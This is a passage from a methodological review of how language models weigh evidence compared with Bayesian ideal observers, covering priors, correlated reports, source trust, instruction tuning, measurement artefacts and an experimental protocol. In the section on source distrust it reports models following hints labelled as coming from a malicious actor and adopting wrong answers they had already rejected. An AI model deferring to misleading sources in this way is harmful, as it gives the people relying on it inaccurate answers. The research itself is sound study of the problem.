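Neither task tests the hardest case for attention, which is adding up a hundred weak pieces of evidence about something fixed. In the matching puzzle, each pair rules out possibilities with certainty. In the hidden Markov task, the state keeps changing, so old evidence soon stops mattering. The coin experiment in *Learning Source Structure* (2026) comes closer. One transformer was trained on coins with two possible biases and another on coins with any bias, and each learned the rule that suits its prior. In this account, attention collects the counts, and the feed-forward layers learn how to use them.

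Even on artificial tasks, a transformer's success depends on details that make no difference to an ideal observer. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, gave transformers pairs of inputs and outputs from a set of 16 symbols. The rule was either a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places around a circle, or an arbitrary one-to-one matching. A rotation is far more specific, so evidence for it builds up fast. If the two kinds of rule are equally likely at first and three pairs fit the same rotation, the probability that the rule is a rotation is 0.995.

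A small transformer learned to make this inference when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, with an average error of 0.12 bits. It failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, when Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols in every sequence and listed their order at the start. A network 112 times as large also failed. When the symbols were unfamiliar but kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was 0.009 bits. The architecture and the required inference were the same each time, so the obstacle was learning to do arithmetic with symbols whose meaning kept changing.

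Softmax attention therefore does not by itself explain why a general-purpose language model under-weights evidence. On tasks like these, a transformer can make almost exact Bayesian updates if its training rewards them and the evidence comes in a usable form. When Dalal and colleagues tested leading commercial models on the same kind of task, the models' beliefs moved in the right direction, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the small specialised network. This figure is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens, or a few sampled answers, at each step.

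## Priors, dependence and distrust as explanations

A learner that applies Bayes' theorem exactly can still seem to under-weight evidence if the experimenter assumes a uniform prior, independent observations and an honest source, but the learner does not.

### Models that expect heads

Gupta and colleagues argue that language models update roughly as they should and that most of their errors come from poor priors. To measure the priors, they gave models 50 differently worded prompts about a single coin toss, with no earlier results, and recorded the rescaled probability of heads. The Gemma-2, Phi, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OLMoE models they tested, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters, all favoured heads.

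Telling the models the coin's bias helped little. After a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", base models still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Examples worked better. Gupta and colleagues extended the prompt with up to 100 coin-flip results ("heads, then on tails, then on tails"), and three were enough to bring the predictions much closer to the true bias. Even with 100, the predictions did not fully match it. The larger Pythia models were, if anything, slightly worse at using the examples, but Samanta and colleagues found that larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases.

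These results show that the models start with the wrong priors, but not that those priors cause the errors that remain after 100 tosses. Suppose a model starts with a 70% probability of heads and the coin lands heads 20% of the time. If the prior carries as much weight as two tosses, it leaves an error of only 0.01 after 100 tosses. To leave an error of 0.05, it would need the weight of eleven tosses. Gupta and colleagues measured the probabilities the models start with, but not how many tosses those priors are worth.

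Their own fits also give some reason to doubt their conclusion that priors explain the errors. The forgetting factor was below one in all eight models they fitted, and their filter shrinks the prior along with the old tosses. At Llama-3.1-8B's factor of 0.88, the prior keeps less than 0.2% of its weight after fifty tosses, so it can't explain errors later in the sequence. Some forgetting was sensible in that task, but the argument for priors is still much stronger for short prompts than for long ones.

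Results here can also depend on how the model's belief is measured. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's stated estimate followed a reported rate almost one for one (slope 0.99), while its next-token probability barely changed with the report (slope 0.01). Gupta and colleagues used only next-token probabilities, so they could have missed a belief that the model would have stated if asked.

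### The location and strength of a prior

A prior has a *location*, which is what it predicts before any evidence, as well as a strength. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes using language models to write priors for statistical analysis, gives an example in which both vary. For a coin described as believed to be fair, the model proposed a prior worth ten tosses, half of them heads. For a coin described as strongly biased towards heads, it proposed a prior worth twenty tosses, 90% of them heads. After eight heads and two tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.65 under the first prior, 0.87 under the second and 0.75 under a uniform prior.

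Too much strength can look like discounting. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A prior at 0.5 worth 100 observations gives

$$\frac{50+70}{100+100}=0.60$$

after 100 tosses and 750/1,100 = 0.68 after 1,000. A learner with a uniform prior and a discount exponent of 0.5 counts 100 tosses as 10 and 1,000 as 31.6, so it predicts 0.67 and 0.69. A single prediction can't distinguish the two kinds of learner, because a prior of some other strength would match it, but the course of the predictions can. The strong prior's distance from 0.70 eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the discounting learner's only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The strong prior starts further away, draws level after 2,500 tosses and is closer from then on.

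These differences are small, and a change in the evidence can reveal more. In the last column below, the first 100 tosses contain 70% heads and the next 100 contain 30%:

| Learner | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100 tosses, then 100 with 30% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, uniform prior | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ideal observer, prior at 0.5 worth 100 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Total evidence shrinks (*N* tosses count as √*N*) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
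| Later tosses add less, and each keeps its weight | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Old evidence keeps 95% of its weight per toss | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

(The last row gives averages over the order of tosses within each block.) The reversal identifies the two learners that treat early and late tosses differently. It doesn't distinguish a strong prior from a total that shrinks with length. Only the way the results change as *n* grows can do that. Li and colleagues' measure of weight avoids the problem because the strength of the prior cancels out of it.

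Models sometimes give their priors too little weight, so too strong a prior is not a universal fault either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial preference survives when an outside source proposes an answer. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. An ideal observer keeps its full initial log-odds between the two answers and adds the weight of the report as evidence. In arithmetic, all nine models kept only 20 to 65% of their initial log-odds, which would make evidence look too influential.

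### Observations that overlap

A learner may also assume that the observations are not independent. If they share a source of error, each one partly repeats the others. Suppose each of *n* measurements has an error with variance *s*², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the measurements then has a variance of

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent measurements would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the effective number of observations is

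$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.1, ten observations count as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred count as 9.2 and a thousand count as 9.9. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10. Forgetting also limits the total, but with dependence the order of the observations makes no difference.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler and note that it is exact for normally distributed errors. They also worked out the case of yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are then worth 3.00 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1.00 if the reports are copies. The formula gives 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, so it somewhat overstates the value of such reports.

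A prompt that describes independent tosses of one coin gives a model no reason to assume that the evidence overlaps. Worked examples may give it one, because the same person usually chose them, often from the same dataset and in the same style. Ordinary text also contains a lot of repetition. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that a sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in one collection of training text and about ten times in another. A model trained on such text could learn that repeated statements seldom come from independent sources. But a second toss that lands heads is not a copy of the first, and these counts don't show that models apply what they learn from repeated text to lists of data. Kawada and Kellis did find that repeated evidence had less effect than the sum of its parts, but they also found that its order mattered, which equal correlations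 alone would not explain.

Experiments that tell the model how dependent the reports are give clearer evidence. Shao and colleagues showed four proprietary models six reports, three from each of two sources, along with the reliability of the reports and the correlation between them. They then added an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the correct posterior rose by 0.044. Counting each source once produces almost exactly that much error by itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect, and they under-weighted independent evidence only when the prompt instructed them to.

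The instruction affected Claude Haiku 5.5 differently. It increased the model's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies. This suggests that Haiku had been counting copies as new evidence.

Small models may ignore stated dependence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini to combine reports, some of which relayed earlier ones. Eight relays that added no evidence still moved the models' log-odds by about one unit. When the researchers changed only whether a report was new or relayed, the models' answers changed by 3 to 7% of the correct amount. Training that rewarded the distinction raised this to about 77%. Without that training, the models hardly distinguished relayed reports from new evidence, so an assumption of dependence is unlikely to explain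 any under-reaction in these models.

### Doubt about the source

A reader who doubts a source should also update less. Suppose someone reports the tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and each report is right with probability 0.8. The probability of hearing "heads" is then 0.56 if the coin favors heads and 0.44 if it favors tails, so a report of heads is worth 0.24 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.405 for a fully reliable report. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that a report with reliability *q* is never worth more than log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), however strong the evidence behind it. For a reliability of 0.8, that limit is 1.39.

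If each report goes wrong independently of the others, this discount is the same for every report. Uncertainty about the source as a whole has a different effect, because it makes the reports dependent. Huang and colleagues' model of a source with unknown reliability shows how. Suppose a source has been right seven times and wrong three times, and its reliability had a uniform prior before that. Its first report on a new yes-or-no question is worth log(8/4) = 0.69. If later reports agree, the *n*-th adds

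$$\log\frac{n+7}{n+3}$$

so the tenth adds only 0.27. A hundred agreeing reports add 11.9 in total, as much as about 17 reports from a source known to be right two thirds of the time. Their agreement fits a source that is nearly always right, but it also fits one that is nearly always wrong. An ideal observer's evidence can therefore flatten much as it does under a power law.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, prove a more general result about partial trust. In ordinary Bayesian updating, only the ratio between likelihoods matters. A signal with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under two hypotheses shifts belief exactly as much as one with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004. Noor and Yang drop this property and keep the other properties that characterise Bayesian updating in their framework. They show that a person who satisfies the remaining ones must update as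 follows:

$$P(h\mid s)\propto\big[\tau\,P_{\text{stated}}(s\mid h)+(1-\tau)\,P_{\text{alt}}(s\mid h)\big]\,P(h)$$

Here *s* is the signal, *h* is a hypothesis and τ is the person's trust in the stated account of how signals arise. *P*<sub>alt</sub> is an alternative account, such as that the sender is making things up. The person still applies Bayes' theorem, but to a mixture of the two accounts.

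If trust is 0.8 and the alternative gives the signal a probability of 0.5 under either hypothesis, the common signal above has a Bayes factor of 0.58/0.42 = 1.38, so it keeps 80% of its value in log-odds. The rare signal has a Bayes factor of 0.1048/0.1032 = 1.016 and keeps only 4%, because its rarity is a reason to doubt the stated account. Noor and Yang's example is a text message asking for money, sent by a sibling who almost never texts. An alternative that carries no information about the hypotheses produces conservatism for every signal.

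Partial trust therefore predicts that rarer signals will move beliefs less even when the likelihood ratio is the same, whereas a constant discount does not. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) that found this pattern in people. Imran and colleagues' update slopes for language models were also lower when the evidence strings were less probable, but noise in the calculated likelihoods could have the same effect. A cleaner test would compare urns where the informative colour is common with urns where it is rare, keeping the likelihood ratio the same.

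Experiments that state a source's reliability mostly find too little distrust. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a certain answer. In another version, the hint came from a predictor with a stated accuracy *r*. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

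$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The Bayesian shift is zero at 25% accuracy, which is chance, and negative below it. It rises by 5.89 between accuracies of 5% and 95%, but the observed shift rose by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B, and it was positive even for a predictor with an accuracy of zero. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved both models towards the suggested answer, by about 0.44, compared with at least 2 for a hint from a dog. The models could move away from an answer, since they did so when a professor said that it was wrong, but they made far too little use of the stated accuracy.

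The larger models that Li and colleagues tested also discounted a poor source too little. If a source is right 55% of the time and otherwise uninformative, an ideal observer's first estimate should follow its report with a slope of 0.55. The slope was 0.74 in Qwen3.8-27B, 0.82 in Qwen3-32B and 1.00 in Gemma-3-27B. Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme failure in logic problems, where models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. These models do not distrust sources by default, though distrust could still explain under-reaction to some kinds of text.

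### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning could alter any of these assumptions, because it trains a model how to respond to statements from a user. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a stated bias influenced tuned models more than base models, and tuned models benefited less from examples in the dice task. Tuning therefore seems to shift weight from data to instructions, although it did not change the forgetting factor in the same direction in every model family.

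Training can also make a model stop using information it still has. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences with a two-part hidden state, then rewarded them for decisions that depended on only one part. After fine-tuning on example answers, the decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the unrewarded part as before, but the information about that part that had affected next-token predictions was still 98% as recoverable from the activations. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model reached the same reward without changing this sensitivity. A tuned model that seems to discount evidence may therefore still represent it. However, the unused information in these experiments was irrelevant to the reward, whereas the evidence in a coin task determines the right answer.

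Other rewards could create excessive trust. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with hints from one informative and one uninformative source, then rewarded it equally for following either. The uninformative source came to influence its answers substantially. The response to a dog's opinion could arise in this way, but the researchers could not check whether it did because they had no access to the training stages of the real models.

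### Can a suitable prior excuse anything?

One can describe almost any behaviour as Bayesian with enough freedom to choose the prior and the likelihood. Noor and Yang cite a result by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) that beliefs are consistent with Bayes' theorem as long as the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. For example, a learner might start at 50% for hypothesis A, rise to 51% after a head and fall to 40% after a tail. It seems to ignore heads, but it updates perfectly if it believes that A's coin lands heads 92.7% of the time and B's 89.1%. A critic could reasonably ask what observation would count against the Bayesian account.

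Assumptions chosen to fit one condition must also predict the results in others. Noor and Yang's theorem imposes this requirement by holding trust and the alternative account fixed across every experiment that a given source might describe. For language models, researchers can do the same by estimating an assumption in one condition and holding it fixed in the next.

Li and colleagues' data allow such a test of strong priors. The prior strengths they measured without earlier evidence in the prompt predict how closely each model should follow a record of 64 tosses, with a slope of 64/(*w*<sub>0</sub> + 64). For stated estimates of the next hundred tosses, the predictions compare with the measurements as follows:

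| Model | Prior strength | Predicted slope, 64-toss record | Measured slope, record | Measured slope, same evidence as counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 887 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.9 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The prior roughly fits Qwen3.8-27B's responses, but that model showed little discounting to explain. It falls far short of explaining Qwen3-8B's weak response to the record. Llama-3.1-8B also responded weakly to the record, but it responded more strongly to the counts. Its prior seemed to explain the weak response to the record, but that prior should have made its response to the counts equally weak.

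Dependence fails a similar test as an explanation of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions. Suppose the model treats tosses on the same line as sharing an error, independent of the errors on other lines. A 64-toss record was worth 17 observations when measured against sixteen new tosses on their own line, which would require a correlation of about 0.42 within a line. With that correlation, an eight-toss record would be worth about 15 observations, but in Li and colleagues' control runs it was worth 4.6 and 6.5.

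A defender of the Bayesian account could add the assumption that Qwen3-8B distrusts rows of letters but not counts. That assumption fits the table only because someone chose it after seeing the table. To be justified, it would have to predict something else, for instance that the model follows the row more closely when the prompt states that an independent checker has confirmed every toss.

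## Measurement artefacts and the controls for them

A model that updates exactly like an ideal observer can still seem to discount evidence because of how researchers average, record or elicit its answers. As noted earlier, noisy likelihoods flatten an update slope, and the log-odds of the next outcome level off even for an ideal learner. Several other causes of apparent discounting need their own controls.

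### Averages over different items

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many prompts, which can follow a power law even if no single item does.

Suppose the error on each item falls exponentially, as *e*<sup>−λ*N*</sup> after *N* examples, and the rate λ differs between items. A convenient assumption is that the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape *k* and scale *s*, which has the density

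$$f(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda/s}}{\Gamma(k)\,s^{k}}$$

The average error over all items is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda N}f(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,s^k}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda(N+1/s)}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{s^k\,(N+1/s)^k}=(1+sN)^{-k}$$

For large *N* this is a power law with exponent *k*. With *k* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the mean rate is 0.1. An item with that rate has an error of 0.37 after 10 examples and 0.00005 after 100, while the average error over all items is 0.58 after 10 examples and 0.22 after 100. By the hundredth example, the fast items contribute almost nothing to the average, so the average falls by about 0.5% per example, compared with about 10% at the start, although each item's rate is unchanged.

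Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in repeated attempts at mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls exponentially. They confirmed this exponential fall in the Pythia models for each of 128 problems, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems fell as a power law.

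They also prove that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. A uniform distribution meets this condition with *b* = 1, and the average chance that all *n* attempts fail is then exactly 1/(*n* + 1). If every problem has a success probability above some positive minimum, there are no extremely hard problems to keep the average up, so it eventually falls exponentially too.

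Applying this to examples in a prompt is an inference. Repeated attempts are independent, whereas each example in a prompt can change how the model uses the others. But the arithmetic requires only that items have different rates, and questions about a persona probably differ in how quickly the model's answers settle as examples are added.

The same problem affects log-odds calculated from average probabilities. Suppose every question starts at log-odds of −3, and each example adds 0.4 to the log-odds of half the questions and 0.05 to those of the other half. The average probability is 0.40 after ten examples, 0.56 after twenty and 0.63 after forty. Converted back to log-odds, this average rises by 2.6 over the first ten examples, 0.6 over the next ten and only 0.3 over the next twenty, even though each question's own log-odds rise in a straight line.

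The best control is to fit each item separately. This requires asking the same question at every prompt length and making each longer prompt by adding examples to the shorter one. Drawing new random examples at each length would leave no individual curve to fit. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities also helps, because an average of straight lines is a straight line, but a few extreme values can dominate the average.

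If single items are too noisy to fit well, researchers can estimate how the rates are distributed and calculate the average curve that this distribution implies. Schaeffer and colleagues used the equivalent method for repeated attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth that of a direct power-law fit. A prompt experiment could use this approach to test whether the observed average flattens more than a mixture of straight lines would.

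### Ceilings and compression

A limit on the readout can also make log-odds that grow linearly with the evidence appear to level off. If a readout never exceeds 0.99, its log-odds cannot exceed log 99 = 4.6. In the task with a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, an ideal observer's log-odds rise by 0.405 per head and pass that limit at the twelfth head. After a hundred heads they are 40.5, but the readout still gives 4.6, which corresponds to about eleven heads. A power law fitted to the first and hundredth heads would have a discount exponent of 0.47, entirely because of the readout limit.

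The bend can be gradual. If a model answers at random 2% of the time regardless of its belief, a belief with log-odds of 3 is measured as 2.8, one of 4 as 3.6 and one of 6 as 4.4. By contrast, a readout that multiplies all log-odds by the same factor acts like a constant discount and leaves α unchanged.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that when a model states a prior of 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise it, so researchers cannot measure whether the model responded. It also cites a comparison in which reasoning models seldom gave mid-range probabilities and tended towards the extremes. Dropping answers of 0% and 100% keeps the log-odds finite but selects the cases in which the model was less certain. Replacing 100% with 99% also keeps them finite, but supporting evidence still cannot raise the recorded value.

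The simplest control is to keep the ideal observer's probability away from 0 and 1. Weaker evidence allows a longer record within that limit. If the two possible biases are 55% and 45%, each head adds only 0.2 to the log-odds and each tail subtracts 0.2, so 55 heads and 45 tails give log-odds of 2.0, or a probability of 0.88.

Researchers can also test the readout with one strong piece of evidence. A single observation that is 500 times as probable under A as under B should raise even odds to log-odds of 6.2. If the readout rises that far, a ceiling at 4.6 cannot explain why it stalled there after many weak observations.

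Contrary evidence can also help show whether the model's belief has stopped growing or the readout has reached a ceiling. Suppose 40 heads from the 60/40 coin have left the readout at 4.6. If the belief has kept growing behind a ceiling, the first 28 tails should not change the readout, because a surplus of twelve heads is still enough to reach the limit. If the belief has levelled off, the readout should begin to fall at the first tail, though perhaps only slightly.

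Fitting the limits of the accuracy curve is a weaker remedy. Kowalyshyn and colleagues estimated the starting and final accuracy separately for each graph, so a model that never reached perfect accuracy did not automatically appear to discount evidence. However, a lower ceiling and a higher α both flatten the upper part of the curve, so the data may fit either explanation unless the prompts are long enough for accuracy to level off completely.

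### What the wording of the question changes

The way a researcher elicits a belief can change how certain the model appears, even when the evidence stays the same. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. They requested the values either in separate queries or all in one answer. They also varied the instructions, for example by warning that the points did not determine a unique curve.

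This warning made the predictions spread out with separate queries, as it should have, but had a much smaller effect in joint answers. An unrelated warning changed little, so the models were not just reacting to extra text. In a joint answer, each value depends on the values the model has already written, which makes the curve more consistent with itself but less faithful to the original points. A researcher who compared an experiment using separate queries with one using joint answers could mistake this difference for a difference in how the models weigh evidence.

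Lei and Cooper also revealed the points one by one. The models' confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens in their answers, first fell and then recovered. Correct updating can also lower confidence. Suppose an observer is 98% sure that a curve is a straight line and gives 1% to each of two alternatives. A point that rules out the line can leave the alternatives at 50% each, so the observer becomes less certain. The models could also end up with different beliefs after seeing the same points in a different order, which is a stronger sign of a problem. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves, reached the same final state in every order.

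*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) compared questions asked while evidence was being presented with questions asked only at the end. The timing changed whether early or late evidence had more influence, in the opposite pattern to humans, and these biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. A forgetting factor estimated from repeated questions may therefore not apply to a model that answers only once.

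Asking a model repeated questions in one conversation also leaves its earlier answers in the prompt. Samanta and colleagues showed models the same coin tosses either in a running conversation or all at once in a fresh prompt. The smaller models sometimes gave visibly different predictions in the two formats, so the format accounted for part of their deviation from the ideal observer. The difference was smaller in larger models. Unless a study is about conversations, it is safer to ask each question in a fresh prompt containing only the evidence so far.

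Models may favour a multiple-choice option because of its position. To control for this, Samanta and colleagues asked each question several times, rotating the answers through all the positions, and combined the results. The combined result can depend on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged. Suppose there are two options and a model's belief in one has log-odds of 4, but whichever option comes first gains 3. The two orders give log-odds of 7 and 1, which average to 4. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.865, or log-odds of only 1.9, so the correction itself would make the model appear to discount evidence.

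### Models that describe distributions but do not sample from them

Some experiments ask a model for an outcome many times and treat the frequency of each answer as the model's belief. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that this can fail badly. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

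The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one sample at a time had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, while two ways of asking for a description had an error of 0.03. Instruction tuning raised the average sampling error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. A difference between base and tuned models may therefore come from the readout rather than from how the models update.

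If a model treated a coin record in this way, it would start answering heads as soon as heads were slightly ahead and then keep answering heads. Judging by the answer frequencies, it would seem to over-react extremely to the first few tosses and not respond to the rest. Reading the token probabilities directly does not always solve the problem. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the two most probable answers differed by more than 14 in log-odds, whereas a 70/30 split is a difference of 0.85.

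Jang and colleagues gave the model the target distribution, so their result does not show that models fail in the same way when they infer a probability from data. Next-token probabilities can follow a record quite closely, but control runs by Li and colleagues show that they depend on the layout. When the researchers wrote a record of 64 tosses as a bare stream of zeros and ones instead of in the standard prompt, the slope of the prediction on the record rose from 0.74 to 0.81 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.45 to 1.22 in Qwen3-8B, against an ideal of 0.97. Qwen3-8B therefore under-weighted the record in the standard prompt and over-weighted it in the bare stream.

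Li and colleagues also used two checks that would suit most experiments. First, they interpreted a readout only if the permitted answers had at least 30% of the total probability. This excludes cases where the model is about to write something else, such as a blank line, and rescaling would magnify the small probabilities left for the permitted answers. Second, they wrote the same prompt in four ways and measured how much the predictions varied. The typical difference in next-token probability was equivalent to a slope of 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.10 in Qwen3.8-27B and 0.16 in Qwen3-8B. A difference between two conditions smaller than the model's figure could come from wording alone.

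A model's readouts can disagree even when they reflect a single belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that less capable models' answers to differently framed decisions can sometimes reflect one underlying belief on inconsistent numerical scales. Framing effects were much smaller in the most capable models. To check for a difference in scale, researchers can plot one readout against the other over many prompts. If the points fall on a single rising curve, the readouts may express the same belief. Li and colleagues' results for the smaller models do not fit this pattern, because a record of tosses mainly moved the next-token probability while a reported rate mainly moved the stated estimate.

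*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model acts on the probability it states. If it does, the stated probability should contain all the information about the question that influences the model's action. If the action still helps to predict the truth even when the stated probability is known, the stated probability omits some information that influenced the action. A model could then appear to ignore evidence when it states a probability but still use that evidence when it acts.

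### Length and amount of evidence

Adding observations usually makes the prompt longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Llama 3.1 70B's update slope fell as a game went on. Each round added both text and another action by the opponent, so either could have caused the fall.

One control is to add text that contains no observations. If the belief weakens, length or distance matters, and if it does not, the decline in the original experiment probably came from the number of observations. Li and colleagues used a passage about a town library as this control for steered beliefs.

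The added text has to be neutral, which is hard to guarantee. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's forecasts contradict each other enough for someone to make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Adding context that should not have affected the forecasts changed how much they contradicted each other. Researchers should therefore use several kinds of filler and check that none changes the prediction when the prompt contains no evidence.

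Adding filler also changes the position of the evidence in the prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that prompt length, filler content and task position jointly affected reasoning. Moving a school mathematics problem from the end of a prompt to the middle lowered accuracy by as much as 94 percentage points. On a set of science questions, the drops ranged from 6 to 40 points, and some models were barely affected. An experimenter who put all the filler after the evidence could mistake an effect of position for an effect of length.

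*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* holds the length fixed instead. Each prompt had ten slots. The same evidence appeared in one of four positions, and the same neutral text, in the same order, filled the rest. Comparing log-odds between positions within each case controlled for how persuasive the evidence was. Position had the largest effect on a model trained to output a probability without writing any text, which was also the most accurate forecaster in the main test.

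The converse control puts the same observations into fewer tokens. A summary such as "48 heads and 16 tails" does this, but it also changes the form of the evidence, and models weigh counts differently from lists of outcomes. A better comparison keeps the list and changes only the number of tokens per outcome. Suppose a toss takes one token as a letter and four as a phrase such as "it landed on heads". Then 32 tosses written as phrases and 128 written as letters both take 128 tokens. If the discount depends on length, these two prompts should show the same discount. If it depends on the number of observations, 32 tosses should show the same discount in either form. Also testing 128 tosses written as phrases would show whether the two effects combine.

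### What each explanation predicts

Changing one feature of an experiment at a time can distinguish the explanations. The table applies to the task with two fixed hypotheses and independent evidence, and describes each explanation in its simplest form. Each entry shows how the shortfall changes, where the shortfall is the share of the ideal observer's log-odds that is missing from the model's.

| Explanation | Observations added | Neutral text added | Order reversed | Correct counts written out | Readout changed |
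|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution by other text | Shrinks | Grows | No change | Shrinks | No change |
| Lost count | Grows | Little change | No change | Shrinks | Nearly disappears if the model estimates the coin's bias |
| Wrong prior (initially favours the other hypothesis) | Shrinks | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Forgetting | Grows | Grows only if forgetting depends on text, not observations | Changes, because different outcomes now come last | Shrinks | No change |
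| Artefact: ceiling | Grows once the readout reaches the limit | No change | No change | No change | Shrinks if the new readout has a higher limit |
| Artefact: averaging | Grows in the average but not in single items | No change | No change | No change | Remains if researchers average in the same way |

Dilution and a wrong prior both matter less as observations accumulate, but only dilution gets worse when neutral text is added. A lost count and a ceiling are harder to distinguish, because both cause a growing shortfall that depends on the readout. Writing out the counts reduces the shortfall only when a lost count is the cause. The single strong observation described above also distinguishes them, since a model can use it without counting.

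The reversal test needs a mixed record, for example mostly heads in the first half and mostly tails in the second, because reversing a run of heads changes nothing. The direction in which the model's estimate moves after the reversal shows which end of the record has more influence.

When counts are written out before the estimate, the experimenter should supply the correct numbers rather than ask the model to count. When Li and colleagues made Qwen3.8-27B state a count before its estimate, without any reasoning, only 7% of its counts were correct, and the slope of its estimate on the record fell from 0.97 to 0.68. However, the model may treat supplied counts as a second source of evidence. A control that repeats the original record instead of supplying counts can test whether repetition alone has the same effect.

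Several explanations may be true of the same model. For example, a strong prior could cause most of the discounting in short prompts and forgetting could cause most of it in long ones, so researchers should measure each effect at more than one prompt length.

### A minimal protocol

1. Name the ideal observer. State the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and how each one generates the evidence, and put all of this in the prompt. The coin with two possible biases is a good starting point because every head should add the same amount to the log-odds.

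2. Check that the answers behave like probabilities. Filbry and colleagues treat this as a precondition for any comparison with a Bayesian ideal, and test it by asking about related events in separate chats. At a minimum, the probabilities of A and of B should add up to one when the researcher asks about them separately. The permitted answers should also have enough probability to interpret, and swapping their order or rewording the question should make little difference.

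3. Measure the range of the readout. Record the prediction with no evidence, with neutral text and after one very strong observation. Then choose evidence that keeps the ideal observer well inside that range.

4. Vary the number of observations and the number of tokens independently. Randomise the order, include records that contradict themselves as well as one-sided ones, and use a fresh prompt for each measurement. Repeat the main conditions with a second readout.

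5. Run the analysis on an artificial ideal observer. Give its answers the same rounding, ceiling and random variation as the model's. If the fit finds a discount exponent above zero or an update slope below one, the method produces at least part of the effect. Repeating this with an artificial learner that does discount evidence shows whether the experiment could detect a real effect.

6. Fit the competing accounts to each item separately: no discount, a constant discount, a power law, forgetting and a different prior. Let α fall below zero and φ rise above one. Report the fitted values and their uncertainty as well as the quality of the fit.

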